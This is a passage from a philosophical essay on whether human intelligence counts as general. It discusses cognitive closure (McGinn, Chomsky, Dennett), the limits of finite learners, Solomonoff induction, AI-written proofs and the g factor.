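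Towell's first objection is the No Free Lunch theorem. People may be near the optimum for the kinds of problem their ancestors faced and far from it elsewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject the idea that intelligences can be ranked on a single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Chollet could accept much of this, because he has always said that one must choose a scope before measuring intelligence. But if he means the human scope, being near the optimum is a much smaller achievement than it sounds.

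### What a notebook cannot do

Towell objects to Chollet's point about tools because someone with 500 facts in a notebook can still think about only a few at once. Towell concludes that the reader can never see a pattern that involves all 500 facts and doesn't show up in any small group of them. Nick Bostrom made a more careful version of this point in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggesting that digital minds with larger working memories might intuitively grasp complex relationships that people can handle only by slow calculation.

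Bostrom is probably right, but Towell's version is too strong. If a lamp has 500 switches and is lit whenever an odd number of them are on, someone who knows the positions of only 499 can't tell whether it is lit. Yet a person can easily work it out by going through the switches one at a time, remembering only whether the number on so far is odd or even.

People could even discover such a pattern with paper. Suppose only some of the switches affect the lamp, nobody knows which, and the switches are set at random each day. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to try. But a person could find the answer from a little over 500 days of records by using a standard method of algebra, which combines days in pairs so that switches cancel out. This takes roughly 40 million simple steps. At one second per step, the person would finish in about four years of eight-hour days and would never need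 to keep more than a few numbers in mind.

Towell's main example is protein folding. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that depends on how they all interact. Biologists tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold, a program from Hassabis's company, largely solved this problem for single proteins in 2020. Towell thinks people failed because the solution is too large for working memory, and that AlphaFold succeeded by considering all the interactions at once.

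AlphaFold's design doesn't support this. The program keeps a record for each pair of units and repeatedly updates it by comparing the pair with each third unit. If A is near B and B is near C, for example, A cannot be far from C. Each step is small, and a processor that did the steps one after another would get the same answer as one that did many at once. But a chain of 400 units has 64 million ordered triples. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 60 years of eight-hour days for one round, and the program goes through dozens of rounds with many numbers for every pair.

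AlphaFold also learned from more than 100,000 protein shapes that people had worked out in laboratories. With the right tools, people can also predict some protein shapes. In 2011 players of Foldit, a computer game in which people fold proteins on a screen, took about three weeks to find a good model of an enzyme from a monkey virus, which researchers had failed to do for over a decade. The players worked largely by eye, helped by software that calculated how stable each shape was.

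The notebook objection is strongest for discovery, when nobody knows which facts belong together. Someone with 500 facts in a notebook could compare every pair in about six weeks, at ten seconds a pair and eight hours a day. Comparing every group of three would take about 20 years, and every group of four about 2,400 years. A computer could check every group of three in a second or so, if someone could specify what to look for. But if a person would recognise the connection only on seeing the facts side by side, the computer may not help, and a mind that could hold many more facts together would have an advantage.

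Human experts partly make up for this by learning to see familiar groups of facts as units, as Faloon did with running times. But forming the groups takes years of practice, and grouping facts in the usual way can hide a connection between facts in different groups.

### What a computer leaves to the person

Tools almost entirely remove the human limits on exact storage and routine calculation. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is easy with pencil and paper. The random table that nobody could memorise in a lifetime fits on an ordinary disk.

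For many problems, a computer only raises the limit, sometimes not by much. If a machine needs two years to check every tour of 20 points, one a million times faster could handle only 24 points in the same time. Better methods help much more than faster machines do, as Concorde shows, and most of the methods found so far came from people.

People may also be unable to take in an answer that a computer finds. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. They proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. Reading their 200-terabyte proof would take about five million years at 10 bits per second, the general rate that Zheng and Meister found for human thought. Mathematicians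 still have good reason to believe the result, because they can study the much shorter program that checks the proof.

Some limits apply to machines as much as to people, so tools cannot remove them. No tool can decide for every program whether it will stop, or forecast the weather on a particular day next year from today's measurements. Tools also help little when the goal is for a person to experience something. For example, a computer can draw a hypercube from any side, but the viewer still sees only three-dimensional shapes.

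## Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding

LeCun's remark that people cannot imagine tasks outside their comprehension concerns ideas that no human could have. This limit is more extreme than being unable to picture a hypercube, since people who cannot picture one still know what they are failing to picture. Yampolskiy, who quotes the remark, expects an AGI to discover laws of physics far above human understanding. But people can imagine all the famous examples of human cognitive limits. Anyone can explain what it means to find the longest route or multiply two ten-digit numbers, and the scrambled optic nerve is also easy to describe. Nobody can give an example of an unimaginable task, so the case for such tasks has to be indirect. Philosophers and linguists have been making that case since the 1970s.

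### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which people have the mental ability to solve, and mysteries, which they do not. Mysteries still have answers, which may be ordinary facts of nature. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) calls it a truism that mysteries exist. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different from bodies. He thinks people should be grateful for such limits, because a mind with no built-in limits would have no abilities.

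Chomsky's favourite example is a rat in a maze where the correct path turns right at every prime-numbered junction and left at the others. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he says that no training would help, because the rat lacks the concept of a prime and nobody can give it one. He does not cite an experiment, though few people would expect the rat to succeed. A rat could memorise the turns in a short maze, so an experiment would need to test whether it could continue the pattern in a longer one. A high score would not be enough to show this. Only 23 and 29 are prime between the 21st and 30th junctions, so a rat that always turned left would be right eight times out of ten.

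The argument from animals then goes as follows:

1. Every other species has some concepts that its members could never acquire.
2. Humans are animals too, and their brains are also products of evolution.
3. Therefore there are probably concepts that humans could never acquire.

The word "probably" is needed because humans might be an exception. No other species can write, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that humans can't. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) suggest how humans might be an exception. They compare other animals to adding machines and people to universal computers, which developed from adding machines but have no similarly rigid limits.

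In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor reached Chomsky's conclusion without using animals as evidence. He argued that any mind must have some structure, which restricts what it can represent. He called such a mind epistemically bounded and thought the idea of an unbounded mind was incoherent. One reply is that people can borrow concepts from each other. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still think about elms, because botanists know the difference. In any case, Fodor's argument is too general to support Yampolskiy's position. It implies that every AGI would be bounded too, and it doesn't show that an AGI could think anything people can't.

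Thomas Nagel defended a more modest claim in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that there may be things people could never conceive of. He imagined a species whose members had the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old. They would know a lot about the world but would never understand general relativity. If one of their philosophers argued that nothing exists beyond what they can conceive, that philosopher would be wrong. Humans might be in the same position compared with some higher beings. This is a good reply to the claim that the idea of inconceivable things makes no sense, but it gives no reason to think that any particular question is beyond human understanding.

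### McGinn's cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defined the idea precisely and argued that it applied to the mind–body problem. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp that property or understand that theory. A property may be real even if a mind is closed to it. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though their bodies contain electrons.

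Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, spell out three conditions that this definition implies. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. People cannot see past the edge of the visible universe, but neither could any other observer in the same place, so that is not closure. Second, the obstacle must exist in principle, not just because people lack time or money. Third, it must be complete, so that people could never arrive at a true theory of the property.

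McGinn also distinguishes relative closure, where some other type of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. Only relative closure would support Yampolskiy's second premise, that some agent could learn what no human can.

The question that McGinn thinks is closed to humans is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains it. He then argues that people have no way of forming the concept of P:

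1. People can examine their own experiences by introspection, but this does not reveal how the experiences depend on the brain.
2. They can look at the brain, but the senses show only things laid out in space, and nothing of that kind could explain why there is any experience.
3. They can infer the existence of things they cannot see, as they did with molecules. But such inferences only bring in whatever is necessary to explain the observations, and physical observations of the brain never require anything beyond physical explanations.

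McGinn thinks greater intelligence would not help us explain consciousness. He writes that our descendants will still be stumped, however large their frontal lobes become, if they form their concepts the way we do. "Too hard for our kind of mind?", Fodor's review in the *London Review of Books*, describes this as the possibility that we are "smart in the wrong way". The property of the brain that explains consciousness, which McGinn calls P, might even be quite simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language. He suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts as people form mathematical ones, without relying on perception or introspection, might find the problem easy.

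The third step is the weakest. Researchers can ask people what they are experiencing as well as make physical observations, and look for a theory that explains the reports, the experiences and the brain activity together. McGinn may be right that nobody would need P to explain the brain data alone, but researchers can use the other evidence too. He could reply that such a theory would only list which brain states go with which experiences, without making the connection intelligible. That may be so, but his argument does not prove it.

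Nagel, whose work influenced McGinn, did not draw the same conclusion. In *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, he describes his own position as fairly close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism".

### Whether language makes people different

Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails because people can ask questions. A monkey understands neither a question about electrons nor its answer, so it isn't baffled. People understand questions about consciousness well enough to be baffled by them. He therefore asked for a clear case of an animal or person who was baffled by a question and would stay baffled after hearing the true answer.

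McGinn had already imagined a mind that can form ideas only of things it has perceived. Such a mind might notice that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of molecules. This shows that understanding a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer, but Dennett wanted a real case. A better candidate is someone blind from birth who wonders what it is like to see red, which McGinn mentions for a different purpose. They understand the question in some sense, and no description seems likely to satisfy them. However, they lack an experience that sighted people have no trouble getting, so this does not show that any idea is beyond humans in general.

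Dennett also argued from the fact that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Among all possible books of under 500 pages in short, grammatical English sentences, one must contain the best explanation of consciousness such a book could give. He asked why people who can understand every sentence in that book couldn't understand the book itself.

One answer is that understanding each sentence is not always enough. Many students have followed every line of a proof without seeing why it works. Even the best book of this kind might also be a bad one, if a real explanation needs a concept that English cannot express. English can acquire new words, as it did with "electron", but somebody had to have the concept first. Deutsch thinks people could understand anything that can be explained, and Chomsky makes a similar point in reply. He says that "infinite" does not mean "limitless",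 since English has infinitely many sentences but does not include Greek. The Greek example is odd, because English speakers can learn Greek. His other example is better. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but counting forever will never produce one half.

David Wolpert, who proved the No Free Lunch theorems, applied this kind of doubt to mathematics in his 2022 essay *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* He points out that human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. This might be because reality has a structure that such strings can capture, or because people cannot conceive of any part of reality that does not fit into them. Wolpert compares humans to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot conceive of what a question is.

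Wolpert's essay mostly asks questions and does not try to prove that anything lies beyond human language. If being restricted to finite strings of symbols is a limitation, computers share it, since everything a computer stores or prints is a finite string. So Wolpert's doubt does not support the view that an AI could understand what people cannot.

### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something, which is what he means by closure, or they might have the true theory but be unable to make intuitive sense of it. Quantum mechanics may be an example of the second. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, but many find it impossible to imagine how a particle can be in two places at once. People can also intuitively grasp a false theory, as astronomers did for centuries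 with the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth.

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence is mainly about bafflement, which shows at most that a theory would be hard to grasp. This criticism is fair to his later book but less fair to the 1989 paper, where McGinn's third step is to argue that people could never reach the theory at all.

Boudry and colleagues add that people rarely do science with their brains alone. They imagine alien scientists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that humans would never understand curved space-time, because their brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects. The human brain has hardly changed since then, but people came to understand curved space-time with the help of writing, instruments, mathematics and the work of earlier generations.

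Metaphors helped too, and people can build one on top of another. Isaac Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain so fast that it never lands. Two centuries later, once orbits had become familiar, Ernest Rutherford used them to explain the atom. Physics students still learn his model first, then learn why it fails and move on to a better one. Boudry and colleagues say that students of quantum mechanics have to trust the calculations, while experts can often tell that a result is wrong before working it out. They conclude that if science has a limit, reaching it will probably feel like getting bogged down in a swamp rather than hitting a wall.

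McGinn can accept much of this, since he agrees that people can form concepts of things they cannot perceive. He claims that the methods that worked for atoms will not work for consciousness. A better brain scanner would show more of the brain's activity, but still only activity in space. The success of tools in other fields is therefore only weak evidence against his view.

Chomsky reads the history differently. Before Newton, scientists expected to explain the world as a machine whose parts push each other. Newton's theory had gravity acting across empty space, an idea Newton considered absurd. Chomsky says scientists never made this intelligible. They got used to it and lowered their aims, from understanding the world to having intelligible theories about it. He therefore thinks John Locke and David Hume were right that nature would remain a mystery, whereas McGinn thinks Locke was probably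 wrong about the physical world.

Both agree that Newton's theory worked, so their disagreement is about what counts as understanding. Later physics also makes the example less helpful to Chomsky. Einstein's theory of 1915 removed the feature that Newton found absurd, which was that gravity acts instantly across empty space. In Einstein's theory, matter bends the space-time around it and changes spread at the speed of light, though this is even harder to picture.

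### Finding, checking and understanding

Solving a problem can mean finding an answer, checking that it is right, or understanding why it is right. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding these factors took him three years of Sundays. Anyone can check them in a few minutes by long multiplication, but the multiplication does not explain why the number has those factors.

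Computers have separated these abilities further. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof, which relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Writing in 1994, William Thurston thought they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, which a long computer check did not explain. He thought their unhappiness had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

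In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a result called VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables too, the permanent is the determinant formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The new proofs show that nobody will ever find a comparably fast way to calculate the permanent by addition and multiplication.

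AI systems found these proofs after people had failed for more than 40 years. This is good evidence that AI can be better than people at finding proofs, but it does not show that people could never have found one. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that verifies every step, so people can know that the theorem is true without following the argument. Someone still has to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about.

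Theoretical computer scientists have begun to worry about whether people will understand such proofs. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. The theorist Lance Fortnow reported in November that a group of faculty want hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their own recent papers.

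These measures suggest that the committee does not think AI-written proofs are beyond human understanding, since there would be little point in asking authors to explain something no human could grasp. The committee is concerned that people will not bother to understand the proofs, or will not have time. If AI systems produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can study them, there could be many results that no one understands, even though people could have understood any one of them.

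Formal proofs are also an unlikely place to find cognitive closure. A proof in Lean has to define every new concept in terms of earlier ones, going back to a few basic rules that people wrote. A trained person can follow any single step. The whole proof might be too long to take in, or might never seem to make sense, but then people would be failing to grasp a theory they already had. McGinn's closure would require a concept that people could not reach by any chain of definitions.

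### Why nobody can produce an example

A mind can be provably unable to give the correct answer to a question that another mind can answer. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that any device that observes, predicts or remembers must have certain limits, whatever the laws of physics are. In a simple version of the idea, Ann must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If she says yes, she is wrong because her answer was not no. If she says no, she is wrong because it was. Bob, who is listening, can correctly say whether her answer was no. But Ann understands the question, so the limit is on what she can truthfully say, not on what she can think. A similar question would put Bob or an AI system in the same position.

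It is much harder to give an example of a question beyond human understanding. If people could not understand the question, nobody could state it. If they could understand the question but not the answer, they could only report that they had not yet found the answer, which was once true of every problem that scientists have since solved. People can see that primes are beyond rats because people understand primes, but to see their own limits in the same way, they would have to understand the ideas that are beyond them.

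Chomsky thinks scientists could work out which ideas are beyond human understanding by studying the mind's innate structure. An experiment that Andrea Moro and colleagues published in 2003 shows why this is difficult. They taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that no human language has, such as always putting the word for "not" after the third word. As people learned the real rules, activity increased in Broca's area, a part of the brain important for language. It did not increase in this way for the invented rules, but people learned those too, apparently by other means. So even knowing the limits of one mental faculty well may not show what a person can learn.

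McGinn predicts that many readers will find his thesis incredible, and says it would be hard to believe even if true. That may explain why people reject the thesis, but it doesn't support it. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the thesis is more an intuition than an argument, so critics cannot refute it by attacking its premises. Boudry and colleagues find McGinn's confidence paradoxical. To know that people will never understand consciousness, he would need to know a good deal about consciousness, the human mind, and why the mind cannot understand consciousness, which is more than his own theory says people can know. They think anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination of tools would help, which is almost impossible because nobody knows what tools people will invent. The opposite claim,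 that people could understand everything, is just as hard to prove.

A claim that humans cannot understand the answer to a particular question is easier to test. If someone explained how the brain produces consciousness, that would show McGinn was wrong. Continued failure to explain it would make his view more plausible without proving it.

The best evidence for closure might come from a machine. Suppose an AI system produced a theory of consciousness that reliably predicted what people would report feeling when doctors stimulated their brains in new ways. If generations of scientists studied the theory with the machine's help and none of them could make sense of it, they would have good reason to think that an answer existed and that they could not understand it. They still could not rule out that the next generation would understand it. And if people could not understand the question either,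 they might have no way of telling that the machine had answered it.

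## Whether failing some tasks disproves general intelligence

Yampolskiy holds that a general intelligence must be able to learn anything that any other agent can learn. No human could memorise a long enough random table, but some other agent could. So if his requirement is right, humans are not general intelligences. Nobody can give an example of an idea beyond human understanding, but the argument doesn't depend on one. The reasoning is valid, so only the requirement is open to dispute.

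### What the requirement rules out

No agent with a finite memory can succeed at every task. Suppose an agent with two bits of memory has to study a table of three entries, each 0 or 1, and then recall them. There are eight possible tables, but the agent's memory can be in only four states, so it can give at most four different sets of answers. For at least four of the tables, it will get some entry wrong, however long it studies.

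Every finite agent has tasks that it cannot learn but some other agent can. An agent with S bits of memory has at most 2ˢ states, while a table of S + 1 binary entries can be filled in 2ˢ⁺¹ ways, so the agent must fail to learn at least half of the possible tables. If the table has 20 more entries than the agent has bits, the agent can learn at most about one in a million of them. An agent with a larger memory could learn them all.

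This applies to the AGI that Yampolskiy describes. He thinks of it as a superset of all possible narrow AIs, programs that each do one kind of task. For every table there is a narrow AI that stores it, so a machine containing all of them would need infinite memory. He writes about what AGI will be able to do, but by his own definition nobody could build one. He might reply that an AGI could keep adding disks, but it would then be relying on outside storage, which people can also do by filling notebooks.

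Even with infinite memory, a learner that follows a program would fail some tasks, because it would get every digit wrong in the sequence of 0s and 1s made up of the opposites of its guesses. If it first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, that sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a child could learn. Legg (2006) showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the sequence need not be complicated. The program that produces it is barely longer than the learner's own, and another learner with a program of about the same length predicts it perfectly.

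Mathematicians have described a method that comes close to the requirement. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that it gives a starting weight to every prediction method a computer could carry out, averages their predictions, and shifts weight towards the methods that predict well. The average falls at most log₂(1/w) bits behind a method with starting weight w, where the bits measure how improbable the actual digits were under each method's predictions. If a method starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the average falls at most 10 bits behind it, however long the sequence. But the average does not always settle on the right predictions, even when some method in the pool does. More seriously, no computer can calculate it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

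### Whether "efficiently learnable" helps

Yampolskiy writes that an AGI's domain is "any efficiently learnable capability". This qualification might exclude some of these tasks, but he does not define "efficiently".

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Memorising a table is efficient in this sense, because each extra entry takes one more step. Limiting the time allowed for each prediction does not help either. Legg points out that reversing a digit takes almost no time. If a learner needs a second for each prediction, another program can produce the sequence that defeats it in barely more than a second per digit.

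A fixed limit on the size of the task works better. If only tables that fit in 137 gigabytes count, a computer with slightly more storage could learn any of them, but no unaided human could learn the largest. With a limit of 40 kilobytes, random tables would no longer disqualify people, because someone has memorised 100,000 digits of pi, which contain about that much information. With a limit of a trillion gigabytes, random tables would disqualify every ordinary computer. Whether humans qualify therefore depends on the limit, and the idea of general intelligence doesn't determine what the limit should be.

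Legg proved something similar for sequences. For any number n, there is a learner that can eventually predict every sequence generated by a program of n bits or fewer, and the shortest such learner is itself about n bits long. A learner can therefore be general within a limit, and a higher limit requires a more complicated learner. This makes generality a matter of degree, which is Chollet's view but not Yampolskiy's. According to Majumdar, no agent can solve every problem in an unrestricted class, and if someone restricts the class until an agent can, its success is due entirely to the restriction.

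Even if we exclude rote memorising and count only tasks with short answers, a tiny program can do some tasks that no superintelligence could. The LessWrong wiki's entry *general intelligence* describes one. Someone picks a long random string and runs it through a hash function, which turns it into a code, and the task is to recover the string. Computing the code is easy, but if the function is secure, the only way to get back to the string is to try one candidate after another. For a string of 77 digits, a computer testing a billion billion candidates a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. A tiny program with the string already stored in it can answer immediately.

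Yampolskiy could fairly object that this program has not learned the answer, because its programmer put it there. But all learners have some built-in assumptions, and it is hard to say when these amount to already having the answer. For example, a program whose assumptions narrowed the search to a thousand strings would quickly learn the right one.

### Generality as a matter of degree

Outside this debate, people seldom use "general" so strictly. A general practitioner cannot do heart surgery, and a general store does not sell everything. *Learning to Play* (2026), which is about games in AI research, calls human intelligence general because it lets people cook, read, argue, do mathematics and enjoy a movie. In this sense, human intelligence can be general even if there is a task that people cannot learn.

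Chollet keeps the word "general" but ties it to a scope. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Even a very fit person would die at once on Venus, but nobody would conclude that fitness does not exist. The comparison also shows why it is difficult to put everyone on one scale. The decathlon uses tables of points to turn ten athletic results into a single score. Daley Thompson's winning score at the 1984 Olympics was almost identical to Jürgen Hingsen's world record. The next year officials introduced new tables, which put Thompson 15 points ahead for the same performances.

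Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe general intelligence as a capacity to use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. There are a vast number of tasks one could test and no agreed way to score them. One could list kinds of task and give each a weight, but another equally plausible list could produce a very different score. They still think some comparisons are meaningful, because a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure.

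Some comparisons of generality do not depend on how tasks are weighted. If one agent can learn everything another can, and more, it is more general. By this test, a person is more general than Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, provided that learning chess does not require playing as well as Deep Blue. If each agent can learn something the other cannot, which one is more general may depend on the weights.

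In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also say that generality comes in degrees. They contrast Deep Blue, which could not play checkers, with the methods behind the Go program AlphaGo, which also worked for chess and Atari video games. They admit that nobody has a mature theory of what makes one system more general than another, but they illustrate the idea with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere. Generality may therefore depend less on having many separate skills than on having reusable knowledge.

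If generality is a matter of degree, a strange mistake is little evidence against it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss images that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice, but that an image-recognition program gets completely wrong. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that the program never understood what it was looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Drawing a neat loop when asked for the longest route could be seen as the same kind of mistake.

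Failures on a large and varied set of tasks would be better evidence than the four famous examples, which researchers chose to illustrate human weakness. Even if people were incapable of all four, we could not infer what proportion of tasks they could learn.

### Bats, calculators and amnesia

Nick Bostrom cites bats and calculators as superhuman in a narrow domain, but of the two, only bats can learn. Researchers trained wild frog-eating bats to fly to a phone ringtone for food, and some still responded to it about four years later. Yampolskiy would call a bat general within its own domains. Chollet would say it has a little generality, over a much smaller scope than a person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that people have no neutral reason to give spelling more weight than sonar.

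A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers better than anyone, but it never acquires a new skill. It has no intelligence by Chollet's definition, and the intelligence involved was its designers'. Goldfeder and colleagues would presumably agree, since they measure intelligence by the speed of learning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition includes success at a task as well as adaptability, so the calculator might have a very small amount of intelligence by that definition, if a calculator can have goals.

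Severe amnesia is a harder case for accounts that base general intelligence on learning. After a surgeon removed part of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. Two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, where the average is 100. He also learned to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, improving over three days though he didn't remember practicing on the earlier days.

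Yudkowsky and Soares recommend judging generality by how much a system learns, not how much it knows. Molaison learned very little over months, but over minutes he could follow a conversation or work out an unfamiliar puzzle, as long as nothing distracted him. The operation plainly reduced the range of things he could learn, though it would be odd to say that it destroyed his general intelligence. Both judgments fit an account of general intelligence with many dimensions. Anyone who judges generality by learning alone must also specify how long the learner has and how long the learning must last.

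Humanity as a whole can do things that no individual can. About 3,000 people could together learn the table of a trillion entries, which is too long for any one of them, if each memorised one entry every ten seconds for 120 years. Yampolskiy thinks that an AI combining all the skills of the programs of 2020 would on average outperform any person, but perhaps not humanity "seen as a single agent". He notes that people cannot easily transfer their abilities to one another, whereas programs might be able to.

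Humanity as a whole still fails his strict test. Even if everyone alive could store 50 terabytes, Zheng and Meister's upper bound for one brain, together they could not store a table of 2⁸² random entries. On Chollet's scale, a group is more general than its members but not universal. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* likewise describes societies, and people with computers, as closer to general intelligence than individuals are, but adds that institutions have their own blind spots.

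### Whether calling humans general is circular

Goldfeder and colleagues would object that most of these accounts use human breadth as the standard, which they call circular. Some scales are open to this criticism. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to an earlier scheme that divided AI systems into narrow and general, and proposed five levels instead. A system at the highest level can do the full range of human cognitive tasks, so humans would almost certainly do well on this scale.

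Defining a standard by an example is reasonable, however. Until 1960 a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre. Saying that the bar was a metre long was uninformative, but people could still use the metre to measure other things. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a definition based on humans cannot be evidence that humans are general, but it is not evidence that they are narrow either.

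Other species provide a less circular test, since the tasks they excel at were clearly not chosen to suit natural human abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles an hour, and the sperm whale, which dives deep into the ocean. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed. The LessWrong *general intelligence* entry similarly notes that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb inside it. The flights and dives required tools and cooperation, so they show more about what people can do together than about what one unaided brain can do. They are still evidence of breadth, because humans could have failed at them.

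*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) suggests another way to avoid the circle. Since humans are the only known example of general intelligence, it proposes keeping only the human properties that any general intelligence would need. This is sensible, but deciding which properties are necessary already requires some idea of general intelligence that does not come from humans.

A stronger claim is that humans are what the term "general intelligence" refers to. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes a 2026 article in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks that treats humans as paradigm examples of general intelligence. A paradigm example can turn out not to belong to its category, as whales did when biologists found that they were not fish. But human inability to learn certain tasks would show that humans are not general intelligences only if a general intelligence had to be able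 to learn everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues also call human-centred definitions inconsistent, including Chollet's, which counts humans as general only in a limited sense. There is no contradiction if "general" is a relative term like "large". A mouse can be large for a mouse and still be smaller than a house.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the reply that this is only semantics, and answer that semantics matter a great deal when a word names the goal of a field. They consider copying humans far too limited a goal, but researchers may attempt it if they believe that humans are general. This is a good reason to rename the goal, but it does not make people any less versatile. Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal of superhuman adaptable intelligence also needs a scope, which they restrict to tasks humans can do and others that have "utility", a term they leave undefined. And since they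 call universal generality a myth, humans' lack of it does not distinguish humans from any machine.

### Why intelligence tests cannot settle it

The g factor might look like proof that human intelligence is general. Charles Spearman inferred it in the early twentieth century from correlations between students' marks. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no such relationship. The LessWrong *general intelligence* entry gives an example in which marks in French had a correlation of 0.67 with marks in English and 0.88 with the common factor, g. If the two subjects shared only that factor, their correlation would be the product of each subject's correlation with it. English would then have a correlation of about 0.76 with g, because 0.88 × 0.76 is about 0.67.

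As Chollet noted, intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do. Adding impossible tasks would not change the g factor, because everyone would get the same score on them, and a score that never varies cannot correlate with anything. The g factor could therefore look the same whether humans could learn nearly every task or almost none beyond those in the tests.

g also describes differences between people, while the question about generality concerns abilities that nearly all people share and chimpanzees lack. The LessWrong entry compares using g to study generality with trying to build the first aeroplane by measuring which pigeons fly best and calculating a "Fly-Q" for each. The scores would help predict which pigeon turns fastest, but not explain how birds stay in the air. The entry still counts g as slight evidence for general intelligence, though much weaker than the comparison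 with chimpanzees. Even that may overstate its value as evidence, since researchers have reported signs of a similar factor in tamarin monkeys.

A high IQ score is even weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, doing well on such puzzles may correlate with other abilities, but that would be a fact about humans, and a machine could solve the puzzles without having those other abilities.

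### What remains once the word is gone

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing what people still disagree about. Without the word "general", Hassabis and LeCun agree on a good deal. In the exchange The Decoder reported, Hassabis conceded that finite systems must specialise, and LeCun and his co-authors concede that humans are versatile learners. Both men know that computers play chess better than people. Much of the dispute is over whether humans should be called general, which no experiment could decide.

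They do disagree about how much lies outside the human range. LeCun thinks there is a huge world of tasks that people cannot even imagine. If he means functions without any pattern, he is right, but machines can learn almost none of those either. The dispute is factual only if it is about tasks with a pattern that a machine could learn but people could not, even with years of practice. Recognizing scrambled images may be one such task. People can improve at most of the other well-known examples, and nobody has a good way to estimate how many tasks only machines could learn.

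Another factual question is how much different tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same resources. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity, an effect called negative transfer. They expect that an AI built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would do each job worse than a specialist, unless it developed specialised parts. They grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

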